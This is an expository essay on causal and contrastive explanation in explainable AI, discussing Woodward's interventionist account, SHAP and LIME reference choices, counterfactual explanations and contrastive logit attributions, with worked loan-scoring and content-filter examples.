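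A generalisation does not explain more deeply just because it covers more kinds of things. If we join Galileo's law to Boyle's law, the result applies to more systems than either law alone, but we learn nothing new about what the pressure of a gas depends on. *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (2019) notes that, on the account Woodward developed with Christopher Hitchcock, one can also compare how accurate two generalisations are over their respective ranges.

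Two explanations can fit the data equally well but differ in depth. Woodward describes two systems of equations that imply the same statistics for four variables. Two of the variables affect each other in the first system but not in the second, so the systems give different predictions for what would happen to one of these two variables if someone intervened on the other. If the first system describes the true causes, the second is invariant over a smaller range of interventions, but comparing their fit to existing data would not reveal which one to use.

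### Contrasts between values of variables

Woodward's definition includes a contrast. Anyone who meets it can say what $X$ would have to be for $Y$ to be $y'$, and so can explain why $Y$ is $y$ rather than $y'$. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) quotes Woodward's claim that a causal explanation of an outcome always explains why it, "rather than some alternative, occurred". In the terms used for attributions, the generalisation connects an input contrast, the change from $x$ to $x'$, with an output contrast, the change from $y$ to $y'$.

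Lipton contrasts events in two histories, so he had trouble with the thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell, because there was no second thermometer to compare it with. Woodward doesn't need one, because he treats the temperature and the height of the mercury as variables, and a generalisation relating them covers both rising and falling.

Woodward's account also covers outcomes that don't depend on a particular history. In many species, natural selection leads to equal numbers of males and females, whichever individual births occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interventionists explain why the sex ratio is equal rather than skewed by how much parents must invest in offspring of each sex, since changing the relative investment would change the ratio.

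Woodward's approach also works when two people differ in several ways. Lipton left open how to explain the contrast with a neighbour who had both a higher income and a longer credit history. We can use the formula to calculate what the applicant would have scored with either advantage alone or with both.

Someone still has to choose the variables and the values they can take. If the bank's decision can only be "approve" or "deny", no intervention on the applicant's income will explain why she was not offered a smaller loan. But once the variables and their values are fixed, a single generalisation covers many contrasts. This weakens the case for building an explanation around one foil, although someone with a particular foil in mind still needs to know which part of the generalisation applies to it.

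### Does the most detailed explanation always win?

The philosophers Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that if an explanation is better the more what-if questions it answers, as Woodward holds, then the most detailed explanation seems to be the best. A description of every molecule in a gas would always be better than an explanation in terms of temperature and pressure. Likewise, a list of the millions of weights in a neural network would be the best explanation of any decision the network made, since with enough computing power one could derive the answer to every what-if question from it. Yet hardly anyone would understand the decision better by having the list.

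Woodward's later work suggests a reply. Once we know the values of some coarse variables, finer details may make little or no further difference to the outcome we want to explain. Given the temperature and pressure of a gas, the exact arrangement of its molecules makes almost no difference to its other large-scale properties, so we can leave out the arrangement and still answer questions about those properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this justifies leaving details out, but it gives a case in which more detail makes an explanation worse. Each carcinogen in tobacco smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, whereas smoking makes a difference to most cases.

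The reply works less well for a large neural network than for a gas. As long as the weights stay fixed, the input determines everything inside the network, so a complete rule relating inputs to outputs would cover every change of input. But such a rule may be no shorter than the list of weights. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recommends identifying components of intermediate size, such as groups of neurons that together detect curves in an image, and finding out what each contributes. Intervening on those components also shows things that studying inputs and outputs cannot, such as what the network would do if the curve detector stopped working.

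### Interventions on a model and interventions in the world

The loan formula easily meets Woodward's standard. An auditor can enter any income, leave the other two fields alone and read off the new score. This is an intervention, because it affects the score only through the income field. The formula holds for whatever values the auditor enters, so it is invariant over the whole range of inputs. For example, an income of 44 thousand would have raised the applicant's score to exactly 1.0. The auditor can also use the formula to work out the effect of changing the model itself. If the bank gave each thousand of income a weight of 0.06 instead of 0.05, the applicant's score would be 0.6 and she would still not get the loan.

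Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, point out that a classifier is an unusually simple causal system if we consider only its inputs and its output. Many disputes about causation concern chains of intermediate causes, and there are none here. In their example, a bank accepts applicants who have a job and are either male or own property. Alice has a job but rents her home, and the bank rejects her. Changing only her sex in the application would reverse the decision. If her sex and her lack of property stay the same, no change to her job or address will help her. Both facts describe what happens under interventions, and an auditor looking for discrimination would want to know the first.

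Buijsman adapts Woodward's definition to such systems. Let $b$ be the algorithm and $X_1$ the actual input. A generalisation $G$ explains the output $b(X_1)$ if it comes within a chosen margin $\epsilon$ of that output, and also comes within $\epsilon$ of the correct output for at least one other input $X_2$ that the algorithm treats differently:

$$|G(X_1) - b(X_1)| \le \epsilon, \qquad |G(X_2) - b(X_2)| \le \epsilon, \qquad b(X_1) \neq b(X_2)$$

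The margin has to be smaller than half the difference between the two outputs. Otherwise, a rule that gave the same answer for every input could count as an explanation.

Buijsman treats the algorithm's inputs as the causes, regardless of what causes what in the world. A flagpole causes its shadow, so the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. But if an algorithm calculates the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, the shadow's length explains the algorithm's answer. He counts an explanation as deeper if its generalisation is more accurate, uses more abstract variables or has a broader scope, which can extend beyond a single model. Here he seems to disagree with Woodward and Hitchcock. If another bank uses the same formula, the applicant learns nothing more from that fact about what her own score depends on, though it might help a regulator comparing banks.

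The distinction between the model and the world matters most when the applicant wants to know what to do. Suppose the bank calculates her debt ratio by dividing her debts by her income. Her debts are 13.5 thousand, and a pay rise would also lower her debt ratio, so she would reach the threshold with an income of about 37 thousand instead of 44 thousand. Alternatively, suppose she moves to another city for a job that pays 44 thousand and borrows so much for the move that her debt ratio rises to 55 per cent. Her score would be 2.2 − 2.2 + 0.6 = 0.6, and the bank would turn her down again.

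Neither case shows that the formula is wrong. Woodward himself remarks that changing one variable will have a different overall effect if the change also alters another variable. The income the bank enters and the income the applicant earns are separate variables, and intervening on one is not the same as intervening on the other. To predict the effect of a pay rise, the applicant needs to know how her income affects her debts as well as how the bank scores them. White and d'Avila Garcez report that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera make the same criticism of methods that advise people how to obtain a better decision. Such advice is often impractical or needlessly demanding because it ignores how one change in a person's life leads to others. Fixing this requires a causal model of the relevant part of that person's world, which is rarely available.

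### Removing a feature by intervention

The same distinction bears on how SHAP should treat absent features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by averaging over cases that match the applicant on the features present, and suggested averaging over all the data only as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that averaging over all the data is the correct definition.

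Their argument starts by separating a person's true features from the inputs that someone enters into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, but we can imagine setting some inputs to chosen values while the rest vary as they usually do. Setting an input in this way breaks its connection with the person's other features. The remaining inputs therefore keep their ordinary joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves. If $T$ is the set of features that count as present and $\bar{T}$ is the set of the others, the expected output $Y$ is

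$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})]$$

where $do$ is Judea Pearl's notation for setting variables by intervention. The right-hand side is the plain average over the data. To calculate it, we only need to assume that the inputs cause the output, and we can remain agnostic about how income and debt affect each other in the world.

Janzing and colleagues show the problem with averaging only over cases that match the known inputs, using a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The model outputs the first input and ignores the second, but in the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. The average output is therefore 1/2. Suppose both inputs are 1 in the case to be explained. If we average over the cases where the second input is 1, the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1, because the first input is also 1 in those cases. The second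 input contributes 1/2 when added first and nothing when added last, so its Shapley value is 1/4, although the model never uses it. If we instead set the second input to 1 and let the first vary as it does in the data, the expected output stays at 1/2, so the second input scores 0 and the first receives the full 1/2.

Merrick and Taly found this pattern in their model for recommending movers, where lifting ability received credit that belonged to sex. The score of 1/4 is consistent with the Shapley property that an input scores zero if the function does not depend on it. Janzing and colleagues point out that the function in question is the value function, which does depend on the second input when one averages over matching cases. Because an auditor wants to know whether the *model* depends on that input, they warn against attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating those averages more accurately.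 A drawback of their own solution is that it includes running the model on inputs that never occur in the data, such as a 0 paired with a 1.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses the question about the world. Because changing one feature may change another, it defines Shapley values for a feature's total effect on the prediction and divides that effect into a direct and an indirect part. For the applicant whose debt ratio depends on her income, entering one thousand more as income adds 0.05 to her score. Actually earning one thousand more also lowers her debt ratio, which adds about another 0.06. Calculating the indirect part requires at least partial knowledge of how the features affect one another. Janzing and colleagues' version requires no such knowledge, so it is the better choice for finding out what a model uses, but it can't show the applicant how a pay rise would change her score.

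### What LIME and SHAP supply by this standard

LIME comes closer than SHAP to giving an explanation in Woodward's sense. It fits an equation to the system's outputs for altered inputs, and White and d'Avila Garcez regard this equation as causal. If LIME used the raw values of the loan applicant's features, it should recover coefficients close to 0.05, −0.04 and 0.3, and the applicant could use these to calculate the effect of earning a little more. The standard version for tables sorts incomes into quarters, so it shows only how the output tends to differ when income falls in another quarter.

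Even an accurate slope can mislead outside the range where it holds. White and d'Avila Garcez imagine a bank whose model rejects a Mr Jones, who has an income of \$32,000. The model's output would stay the same until his income reached \$35,000. A slope fitted close to his actual income would be zero, which correctly predicts the effect of a \$1,000 rise but misses the effect of a \$3,000 rise.

A user therefore needs to know how well the equation fits. White and d'Avila Garcez designed their own method, CLEAR, to satisfy Woodward's definition. It fits a local equation, searches for changed inputs that would alter the prediction and compares the equation's estimates with the system's outputs. In one example, a neural network gives a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than \$50,000. CLEAR's equation predicts that the probability would be 0.61 if the person were married, while the network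 gives 0.57, an error of 0.04. An auditor can use such errors to judge whether the equation is accurate enough to answer their questions.

Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model, but White and d'Avila Garcez note that its coefficients are Shapley values, which do not directly give the effect of changing a feature. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, with zeros as the reference, each input scores 1/2. Setting the first input to 0 lowers the output by 1 if the second stays at 1, but makes no difference if the second is already 0. The score of 1/2 is the average of these two effects.

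The loan model is an exception because no feature changes the effect of another, so with a single reference each Shapley value does answer a what-if question. The applicant's Shapley value of −0.5 for income, relative to a neighbour who earns 40 thousand, means that she would have scored 0.5 higher with his income. For other models too, when SHAP removes features by intervention, it calculates each marginal contribution by comparing outputs for changed inputs. Each comparison answers a what-if question, but the published scores are only averages of these answers. If the model's features interact, the individual answers can't be recovered from the averages.

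### Does a single counterfactual explain a decision?

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of a person with an income of £30,000 who was denied a loan but would have been offered one if their income had been £45,000. Such an explanation includes both a foil and an input that would have produced it, so it looks exemplary by the contrastive standard.

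White and d'Avila Garcez argue that a single counterfactual explains little. If Mr Jones learns only that he would have got his loan with an income of \$35,000, he doesn't know how much his income mattered compared with his age or education, whether the model responds to income gradually or all at once, or how income interacts with his other features. For example, an income of \$34,000 might have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. They ask us to imagine physicists who listed individual counterfactual cases and never looked for the equations behind them. On their view, a satisfactory explanation needs both the cases and an approximately true equation that supports them.

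The best reply is that Woodward's own definition sets a very low minimum, as Buijsman observes, because the generalisation may contain errors and has to cover only one case with a different outcome. "Denied at \$32,000, approved at \$35,000, with everything else the same" arguably meets that minimum. White and d'Avila Garcez themselves allow that counterfactuals may be shallow causal explanations, so the disagreement is largely about how much depth people need. In *Explainable AI and causal understanding*, Baron (2023) also starts from Pearl and Woodward and concludes that counterfactuals can provide causal understanding, but only within limits.

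Buijsman agrees with White and d'Avila Garcez but explains why counterfactuals often seem sufficient. If someone says that a window would not have broken had the baseball been slower, we understand because we already know that glass breaks when something hits it hard enough. The window also would not have broken if the Earth had been much heavier, because the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but saying so explains nothing to anyone who doesn't know the physics. Loan applicants, similarly, tend to make sense of a counterfactual about income by assuming that a higher income means a larger loan. With a machine-learning model, people may assume the wrong rule. One image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel a banana, but classified the picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue.

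Buijsman cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues as evidence that people need the rule. Participants shown two contrasting cases for each decision did no better than those shown no explanation at identifying the factor behind the decision or predicting what the system would do. Participants shown a rule were better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting. The rules were themselves counterfactual, for example that the system would have advised a normal dose of insulin if the patient had drunk at most one unit of alcohol. The experiment therefore supports stating the condition under which the outcome changes, but gives no reason to drop the contrast. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the rules did not improve predictions because each applied to only one decision, which in Woodward's terms would make them too shallow.

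## The case for stating what SHAP and LIME compare the input with

Some people who work on attribution methods think that scores should always come with their reference. They argue that because Shapley scores add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, someone who sees them without $r$ knows that they account for a difference, but not which one. SHAP and LIME can't produce scores without comparing the input with something, so naming the comparison adds no new assumption. People who doubt that every explanation needs a contrast can accept this argument too, because it rests only on how the two methods calculate their scores.

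### One applicant and two references

In the loan model, changing one input changes the score by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. A feature's marginal contribution is therefore the same in every order, and its Shapley value relative to a single reference is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ in the bank's formula. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive the same result for linear models with independent features, using each feature's average as the reference value.

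The applicant has an income of 30 thousand, a debt ratio of 45 per cent and 2 years of credit history, and she scores 0.3. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 thousand, a debt ratio of 35 per cent and 6 years of credit history. Suppose too that the bank only just approved someone with an income of 32 thousand, a debt ratio of 25 per cent and 1.5 years of credit history. The applicant's scores relative to each of these are as follows.

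| Reference | Reference's output | Income | Debt ratio | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 2.9 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.6 |
| Barely approved applicant | 1.05 | −0.1 | −0.8 | +0.15 | −0.75 |

If the bank had to give her one main reason, it would be her short credit history in the first row and her debts in the second. In the second row, her credit history counts slightly in her favour because it is half a year longer than the other person's. Both rows are correct. The first explains why she is so far below the average applicant, who easily clears the threshold of 1.0, and the second explains why she fell short of someone who barely cleared it. An applicant who receives only the three numbers in the first row could easily mistake them for the second explanation.

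Calling the second reference "a barely approved applicant" would still be too vague. Someone with the applicant's debt ratio and credit history but an income of 44 thousand scores exactly 1.0, so the bank would barely approve that person too. Relative to that reference, income gets the whole −0.7 and the other two features get 0. A useful report therefore has to include the reference's values or, for a set of references, the method for obtaining the set.

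### Averages over many references

SHAP usually compares an input with a whole set of references. In symbols, Merrick and Taly's result about such sets is

$$\phi(v_{x,D}) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\,[\phi(v_{x,R})]$$

The left side gives the scores relative to a distribution $D$ of references. The right side gives the average of the scores relative to a single reference $R$ drawn from $D$. The two sides are equal because the value function for $D$ is the average of the value functions for the single references, and a Shapley value is a weighted sum of values, so it averages in the same way. The result does not cover SHAP as Lundberg and Lee originally defined it, because that definition conditions on the features present, which changes the cases being averaged from one subset of features to the next.

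To illustrate the result, suppose the removal company's model instead recommends only men who lift well. If we code each input as 1 or 0, the output is the product of the two. We want to explain why the model recommends a man who lifts well. There are only four possible references, and Merrick and Taly compare three methods that weight them differently. Kernel SHAP weights each reference by its share of the data. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) draws each absent feature separately, from its own distribution. IME gives every possible input the same weight.

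| Reference | Scores (sex, lifting) | Weight in Kernel SHAP | Weight in QII | Weight in IME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, lifts badly | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Woman, lifts well | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Man, lifts badly | 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Man, lifts well | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.075, 0.475 | 0.375, 0.375 |

The model treats its two inputs the same way, yet Kernel SHAP gives lifting nine times as much credit as sex. This is because nine in ten people in the data are men, so most references are the same sex as the applicant. The bottom row is hard to interpret without the weights, but anyone who has them can recalculate it.

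The same reasoning explains why sex scored only 0.10 in the company's first model, even though that model uses nothing else. Sex scores 1 relative to any woman and 0 relative to any man, and women make up a tenth of the data, so the average is 0.10. Knowing the reference would keep an auditor from wrongly concluding from this score that sex hardly matters in the model.

### How Merrick and Taly choose and report references

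Merrick and Taly conclude that the choice of reference should not be a hidden detail of the software. They propose a procedure called *formulate, approximate, explain*, in which the person who wants the explanation first chooses a question. For example, to ask why grading software gave a student a B+ instead of an A−, that person would compare the student's work with submissions that received an A−, rather than with every submission.

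One test uses a model that predicts whether borrowers from the lending company Lending Club will default. The model gives a borrower with a high income a default score of 0.28, which leads to a rejection if the lender accepts only the best 15 per cent of applications. Compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts has an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each have 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, recently opened accounts have 0.11, and the other three have 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The first comparison explains a rejection poorly, since 85 per cent of the applicants it uses would also be rejected. Recently opened accounts are the main reason in both comparisons, but the second reveals three further reasons that the first would have led the borrower to dismiss.

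The second step is to draw references from the chosen group and calculate the scores relative to each of them. Because the final score is an average over a sample, one can attach an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval to it:

$$\bar{\phi}_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s_i}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of references and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s scores across them. Merrick and Taly apply this to a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. With 100 references, the interval for the hour of the day runs from −36 to 15, so the sample does not even settle whether the hour raises or lowers the prediction. With the full test set, it runs from 0.0 to 5.1. At the time, the official Kernel SHAP software issued a warning if a user supplied *more* than 100 references.

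The last step is to summarise the scores, and an average can be a bad summary even when the sample is large. In the bicycle example, the hour's average score is only 3, compared with 47 for temperature, on a prediction of 210 rentals. Yet the hour has the largest score in absolute value against more than 60 per cent of the individual references. Its positive and negative scores largely cancel because some references are busy hours and others are quiet ones. The loan model can produce a similar result. If we give equal weight to the average applicant and the barely approved one, the applicant's scores are −0.55 for income, −0.6 for debt and −0.525 for credit history. A reader would conclude that the three reasons are about equally important, although they aren't in either comparison on its own.

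Merrick and Taly therefore recommend checking how widely the scores vary before relying on their average, and they group references that produce similar scores. One of their models predicts whether a person earns more than \$50,000, and its prediction for one well-educated person is surprisingly low. Education scores −0.01 relative to everyone in the data. But over half of the references are people much like this one, with equally low predictions, and they pull every average towards zero. Education scores −0.47 relative to a group that makes up 2.1 per cent of the references and has an average prediction of 0.67.

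Weighting every possible input equally would not have helped here. With equal weights, capital gains receive a score of −0.79, because nearly all the references have some, whereas more than 90 per cent of the people in the data have none. The three case studies each concern one prediction from a five-feature model, and Merrick and Taly picked two of them because the prediction was counter-intuitive. The case studies show that the reference can change an explanation a great deal, but not how often it does.

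### Why the uniqueness theorem does not choose a reference

The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values can't determine which reference to use, because it applies only once someone has chosen a value function, and the reference is part of that function. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that attributions can differ greatly depending on the value function chosen.

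Lundberg and Lee's value function, which averages over matching cases, can give continuous features equal scores regardless of how much the model uses them. Suppose that nobody else in the bank's data has exactly the applicant's income, debt ratio or length of credit history. Once any one feature is known, she is the only matching case, so whichever feature comes first receives the whole difference from the average. Each feature comes first equally often, so all three receive the same score whatever weights the bank's formula uses. If the average output is 2.9, that score is about −0.87. Sundararajan and Najmi report the same effect in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical scores, although the model used only three.

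They also find a gap in Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem, which derives uniqueness from three conditions without requiring that features with the same role get the same score (symmetry). Their counterexample is a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1, with references that are almost always 0. Shapley values give each feature about 1/3. A rule that always adds the features in the same order and scores each by its marginal contribution also meets the three conditions, but it gives nearly all the credit to the last feature added.

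Sundararajan and Najmi prove their own uniqueness result for Shapley values relative to a single reference. But the result depends on which conditions the method must satisfy, and a different set leads to Integrated Gradients. For example, the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ has an output of 216 at the input (5, 1), with zeros as the reference. Shapley values divide this output into 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs. The scores are therefore ambiguous if a report names the reference but not the method.

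They regard the freedom to choose a reference as useful because it lets an explanation fit its purpose. A person refused a loan may want to hear only about things she can change, which is possible if the reference matches her on everything else. The applicant can't lengthen her credit history quickly, so the bank could compare her with someone who also has 2 years of history, but has an income of 36 thousand and a debt ratio of 35 per cent. That person scores exactly 1.0. Relative to this reference, the applicant's income contributes −0.3 to her score, her debt −0.4 and her credit history 0.

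The same technique could mislead an auditor. A feature always scores 0 if the reference has the same value for it, however the model uses that feature. A company that compared every rejected woman with an accepted woman would always get a score of 0 for sex, even if its model discriminated heavily against women. This is perhaps the best reason for an auditor to insist on seeing the reference, since the scores alone would look reassuring.

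Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that it takes effort to choose a reference and work out how it affects the explanation, and that sometimes no reference is clearly best. In that case, they suggest averaging over several, which brings back the problems with averages that Merrick and Taly describe.

### What LIME compares the input with

LIME has no setting called a reference, so its comparison is harder to see. It comes from the altered copies to which LIME fits its linear model. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* works out what the standard version for tables calculates when the number of copies is large. For a linear model, the score of feature $j$ is

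$$\beta_j = w_j\,\bigl(m_{j,\text{own}} - \bar{m}_{j,\text{other}}\bigr)$$

where $m_{j,\text{own}}$ is the average value that LIME samples from the range containing the actual input, and $\bar{m}_{j,\text{other}}$ is the mean of the corresponding averages for the other ranges. This has the same form as the Shapley value for a linear model. The difference is that the average of the applicant's range replaces her own value, and the average of the other ranges replaces the reference.

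Suppose the average incomes in the four quarters of the bank's data are 25, 40, 55 and 80 thousand, and the applicant's 30 thousand falls in the lowest quarter. The other three averages have a mean of about 58.3 thousand, so LIME gives her income a score of 0.05 × (25 − 58.3), or about −1.67. SHAP gave it −1.0 relative to the average applicant. Someone who earned 20 thousand would get the same −1.67 from LIME, because the score depends only on the quarter. If a small pay rise moved the applicant into the second quarter, her income score would jump to about −0.67, although the output of the bank's formula would hardly change.

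LIME's choice of ranges can give an important feature a score of 0. This happens when the average of the input's own range equals the mean of the other ranges' averages, however large the feature's weight. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows this with a linear model of ten features, data spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an input near the middle. With four ranges per feature, the scores are clearly different from zero, but with five, the input falls in the central range on every feature and all ten scores are close to zero.

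For other models, the formula is more complicated, but if LIME gives all copies nearly equal weight, a feature's score is the average output for copies in the same range as the input minus the average output for copies in the other ranges. LIME usually displays each score next to the input's own range, such as "income below 32 thousand", but doesn't state what that range is compared with.

According to its documentation, the LIME package makes this comparison by default, using 5,000 altered copies. If a user turns off the division into ranges, the package draws values around the average of the data, unless the user changes another setting to draw them around the input itself.

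The default weighting does little to make the comparison local. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, a copy that falls in a different range from the input on $k$ features has the weight

$$\exp\left(-\frac{k}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the *kernel width*, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The package sets $\nu$ to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With this setting, a copy that differs from the input on *every* feature still has about 41 per cent of the weight of a copy that matches it on all of them, however many features there are. The default comparison is therefore largely with the population that the data set represents. A LIME report that aimed to state its comparison would have to name this data set, the boundaries of the ranges and the kernel width. The width matters because, for some non-linear models, changing it can reverse the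 sign of a score.

SHAP can also use a comparison without the user noticing. According to the SHAP package's documentation, its method for decision trees can run without background data from the user. The training data then serves as the reference, through counts stored in the model of how many training cases followed each path through the trees.

### Do Shapley values make good contrastive statements?

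If an attribution already contains a contrast, we should be able to read it as a contrastive explanation. Kumar and colleagues try this and find the results unsatisfactory. With the usual background data, the scores explain why the model outputs $f(x)$ rather than its average output. But there may be no input that produces the average output, in which case nobody would have expected it. The first removal-company model, for example, gives everyone either 0 or 1, and its average output is 0.9, so nobody would ask why it gave a man 1 rather than 0.9.

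Merrick and Taly's procedure largely answers this objection, because every reference it compares the input with can be a real case with a real output. Kumar and colleagues accept that the procedure changes the question to "Why $f(x)$ rather than $f(r)$?", but they raise two further objections.

Kumar and colleagues argue that a Shapley value averages over every order in which features can be added, whereas people select the contrasts that matter to them. They borrow an example from Miller's account of Lipton, in which a species of beetle grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. To explain why one beetle's wings grew long when another's did not, people would cite the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues think that dividing the credit among the temperature and the two mutations conflicts with this preference.

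The conflict depends on the reference. If we compare a beetle that has both mutations and lives at the right temperature with one that has neither mutation and lives at another temperature, the temperature has a Shapley value of 2/3 and each mutation has 1/6. If the second beetle differs only in temperature, the temperature gets 1 and the mutations get 0. Choosing this reference makes the selection that Kumar and colleagues say is missing. This works less well if no available reference isolates the factor that interests the person asking.

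They also object that Shapley values don't tell people what to do, even with a desirable reference. Their example is a model with a single input, $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ varies around 0 in the data and the average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the input's Shapley value is +2. The person might conclude that raising $x$ further would raise the output, but any change to $x$ would lower it.

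Stating the reference helps prevent this mistake by making clear that +2 describes the difference between this person and the people in the data, not how the model behaves at values of $x$ beyond the person's own. Someone who wants to know the effect of a particular change should still run the model again with the changed input. Stating the reference is therefore of limited use, but the objection is not a reason to leave it out.

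### A checklist for reporting attributions

Sarpong and Commey turned the case for disclosure into a ten-item checklist in July 2026. They offer it to researchers and reviewers as a proposal, and say that it is not a standard that the research community has ratified. It asks anyone who reports an attribution to state:

1. the model, its training data, the input and the output that the scores divide up;
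2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display;
3. the reference, or the distribution of references and the number of samples;
4. the value function or, for methods like LIME, how the method alters inputs;
5. the path or the way of sampling subsets of features;
6. which mathematical conditions the method meets;
7. the approximation error, sample sizes and random seeds;
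8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the scores change when someone randomises the model's parameters;
9. a measure of how faithful the scores are to the model, and one of how stable they are;
10. the known weaknesses of the method that apply to the case.

Sarpong and Commey accept that scores change with the reference, because changing the reference changes the question. They fault researchers who don't state their reference or who present the resulting scores as the only correct ones. They apply the same idea to disagreements between methods, where two attributions may both be correct if they explain different outputs, divide the input into different features, or use different value functions or references. They say a researcher should check that the methods match in all these respects, and then rule out sampling error, before reporting that they disagree.

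Sarpong and Commey's worked example is a credit-risk model that predicts default from 14 features. In the report for this model, they state that the references are 1,000 samples from the training data, and they warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores may understate their joint effect. This is enough for an outsider with access to the model and data to repeat the calculation. But if the report concerned a rejected applicant, it would compare her with a sample of the whole training data, the kind of comparison that Merrick and Taly criticise. The third item on the checklist covers what the reference is, but no item covers why it suits the question. Sarpong and Commey intend the checklist to help readers judge whether an attribution is appropriate for their purpose, but readers have to make that judgement themselves.

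The checklist also has no item for the foil. The first item records which output the scores explain, such as the logit for one class or the probability of default. If the bank can only approve or deny a loan, this also identifies the foil. But if the bank's model has separate scores for approval, denial and a smaller loan, the bank could complete all ten items for the denial score without explaining why the applicant was not offered a smaller loan. The first item allows other quantities, so the bank could report the difference between the scores for denial and a smaller loan, but the checklist would not prompt it to.

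## The case for explaining one output against another

An attribution that states its reference may still not identify the foil, the alternative outcome in the comparison. Some researchers therefore think that the explanation should contrast outputs. To explain why a model gave outcome $c$ rather than outcome $k$, they attribute the difference between the two logits instead of the logit for $c$ alone.

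Their best argument concerns how classifiers reach decisions. A classifier with several outcomes usually turns its logits, written $\ell$, into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same amount. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A feature that raises every logit by 10 therefore has no effect on the decision, yet an attribution for a single logit gives it a score of 10.

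### Subtracting one attribution from another

Shapley values are linear in the model, which means that the attribution of a difference between two outputs is the difference between their attributions:

$$\phi_i(f_c - f_k) = \phi_i(f_c) - \phi_i(f_k)$$

The Shapley values for the difference between two outputs equal the values for one output minus the values for the other, if both use the same reference and the same rule for filling in absent features. This is because the value function for the difference is one output's value function minus the other's, and a Shapley value is a weighted sum of the value function's values. Scores average over references for the same reason. Integrated Gradients is linear too. LIME's coefficients subtract if LIME uses the same altered copies, weights and features for both outputs, but it usually selects features separately for each, so the two lists may not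 match.

It makes no difference whether one subtracts logits or log-probabilities. The logarithm of $p_c$ is $\ell_c$ minus the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula. That sum is the same for every outcome, so it cancels:

$$\log p_c - \log p_k = \ell_c - \ell_k$$

A logit difference of 1 therefore means that $c$ is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as $k$. A difference in raw probabilities doesn't determine this ratio, and attributing $p_c - p_k$ generally gives different scores from attributing the logit difference.

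If subtraction is all it takes to produce them, contrastive attributions contain nothing new for anyone who already has the scores for every outcome. But a person who receives only the scores for the predicted outcome can't work out any contrast from them. A language model has a logit for each of the tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next, so nobody could read the full set of scores, and someone has to choose a foil.

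### A content filter with three outcomes

Suppose a chatbot company's filter can block an incoming message, send it to a human reviewer or allow it. The filter chooses the outcome with the highest logit. Two features of a message affect the logits, and their effects are additive.

| | Block | Human review | Allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits with neither feature | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Effect of technical terms | +3 | +3 | −2 |
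| Effect of asking for quantities | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Logits with both features | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The filter blocks a message that has both features. With a message that has neither as the reference, the Shapley scores depend on the question:

| Question | Technical terms | Asks for quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Why blocked? | 3 | 1 |
| Why blocked rather than reviewed? | 0 | 2 |
| Why blocked rather than allowed? | 5 | 1 |

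Technical terms have the highest score for "why blocked?", but they don't explain why the filter blocked the message instead of sending it to a reviewer, because they favour both outcomes equally. Without the technical terms, the logits for block, review and allow are 1, 0 and 3, and the filter allows the message. Without the request for quantities, they are 3, 4 and 1, and the message goes to a reviewer. The scores for blocking alone would mislead a manager who wants to know why so few of these messages reach a reviewer.

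The score of 0 could also mislead an auditor. Suppose the first feature were a regional dialect rather than technical terms. An auditor who saw only the scores for "why blocked rather than reviewed?" could conclude that dialect had no influence, although the filter would have allowed the same message in standard English. A company could hide discrimination by choosing a convenient foil, just as it could by comparing rejected women only with accepted women. To rule out an influence, the auditor would need to see scores for the contrast with every outcome that matters.

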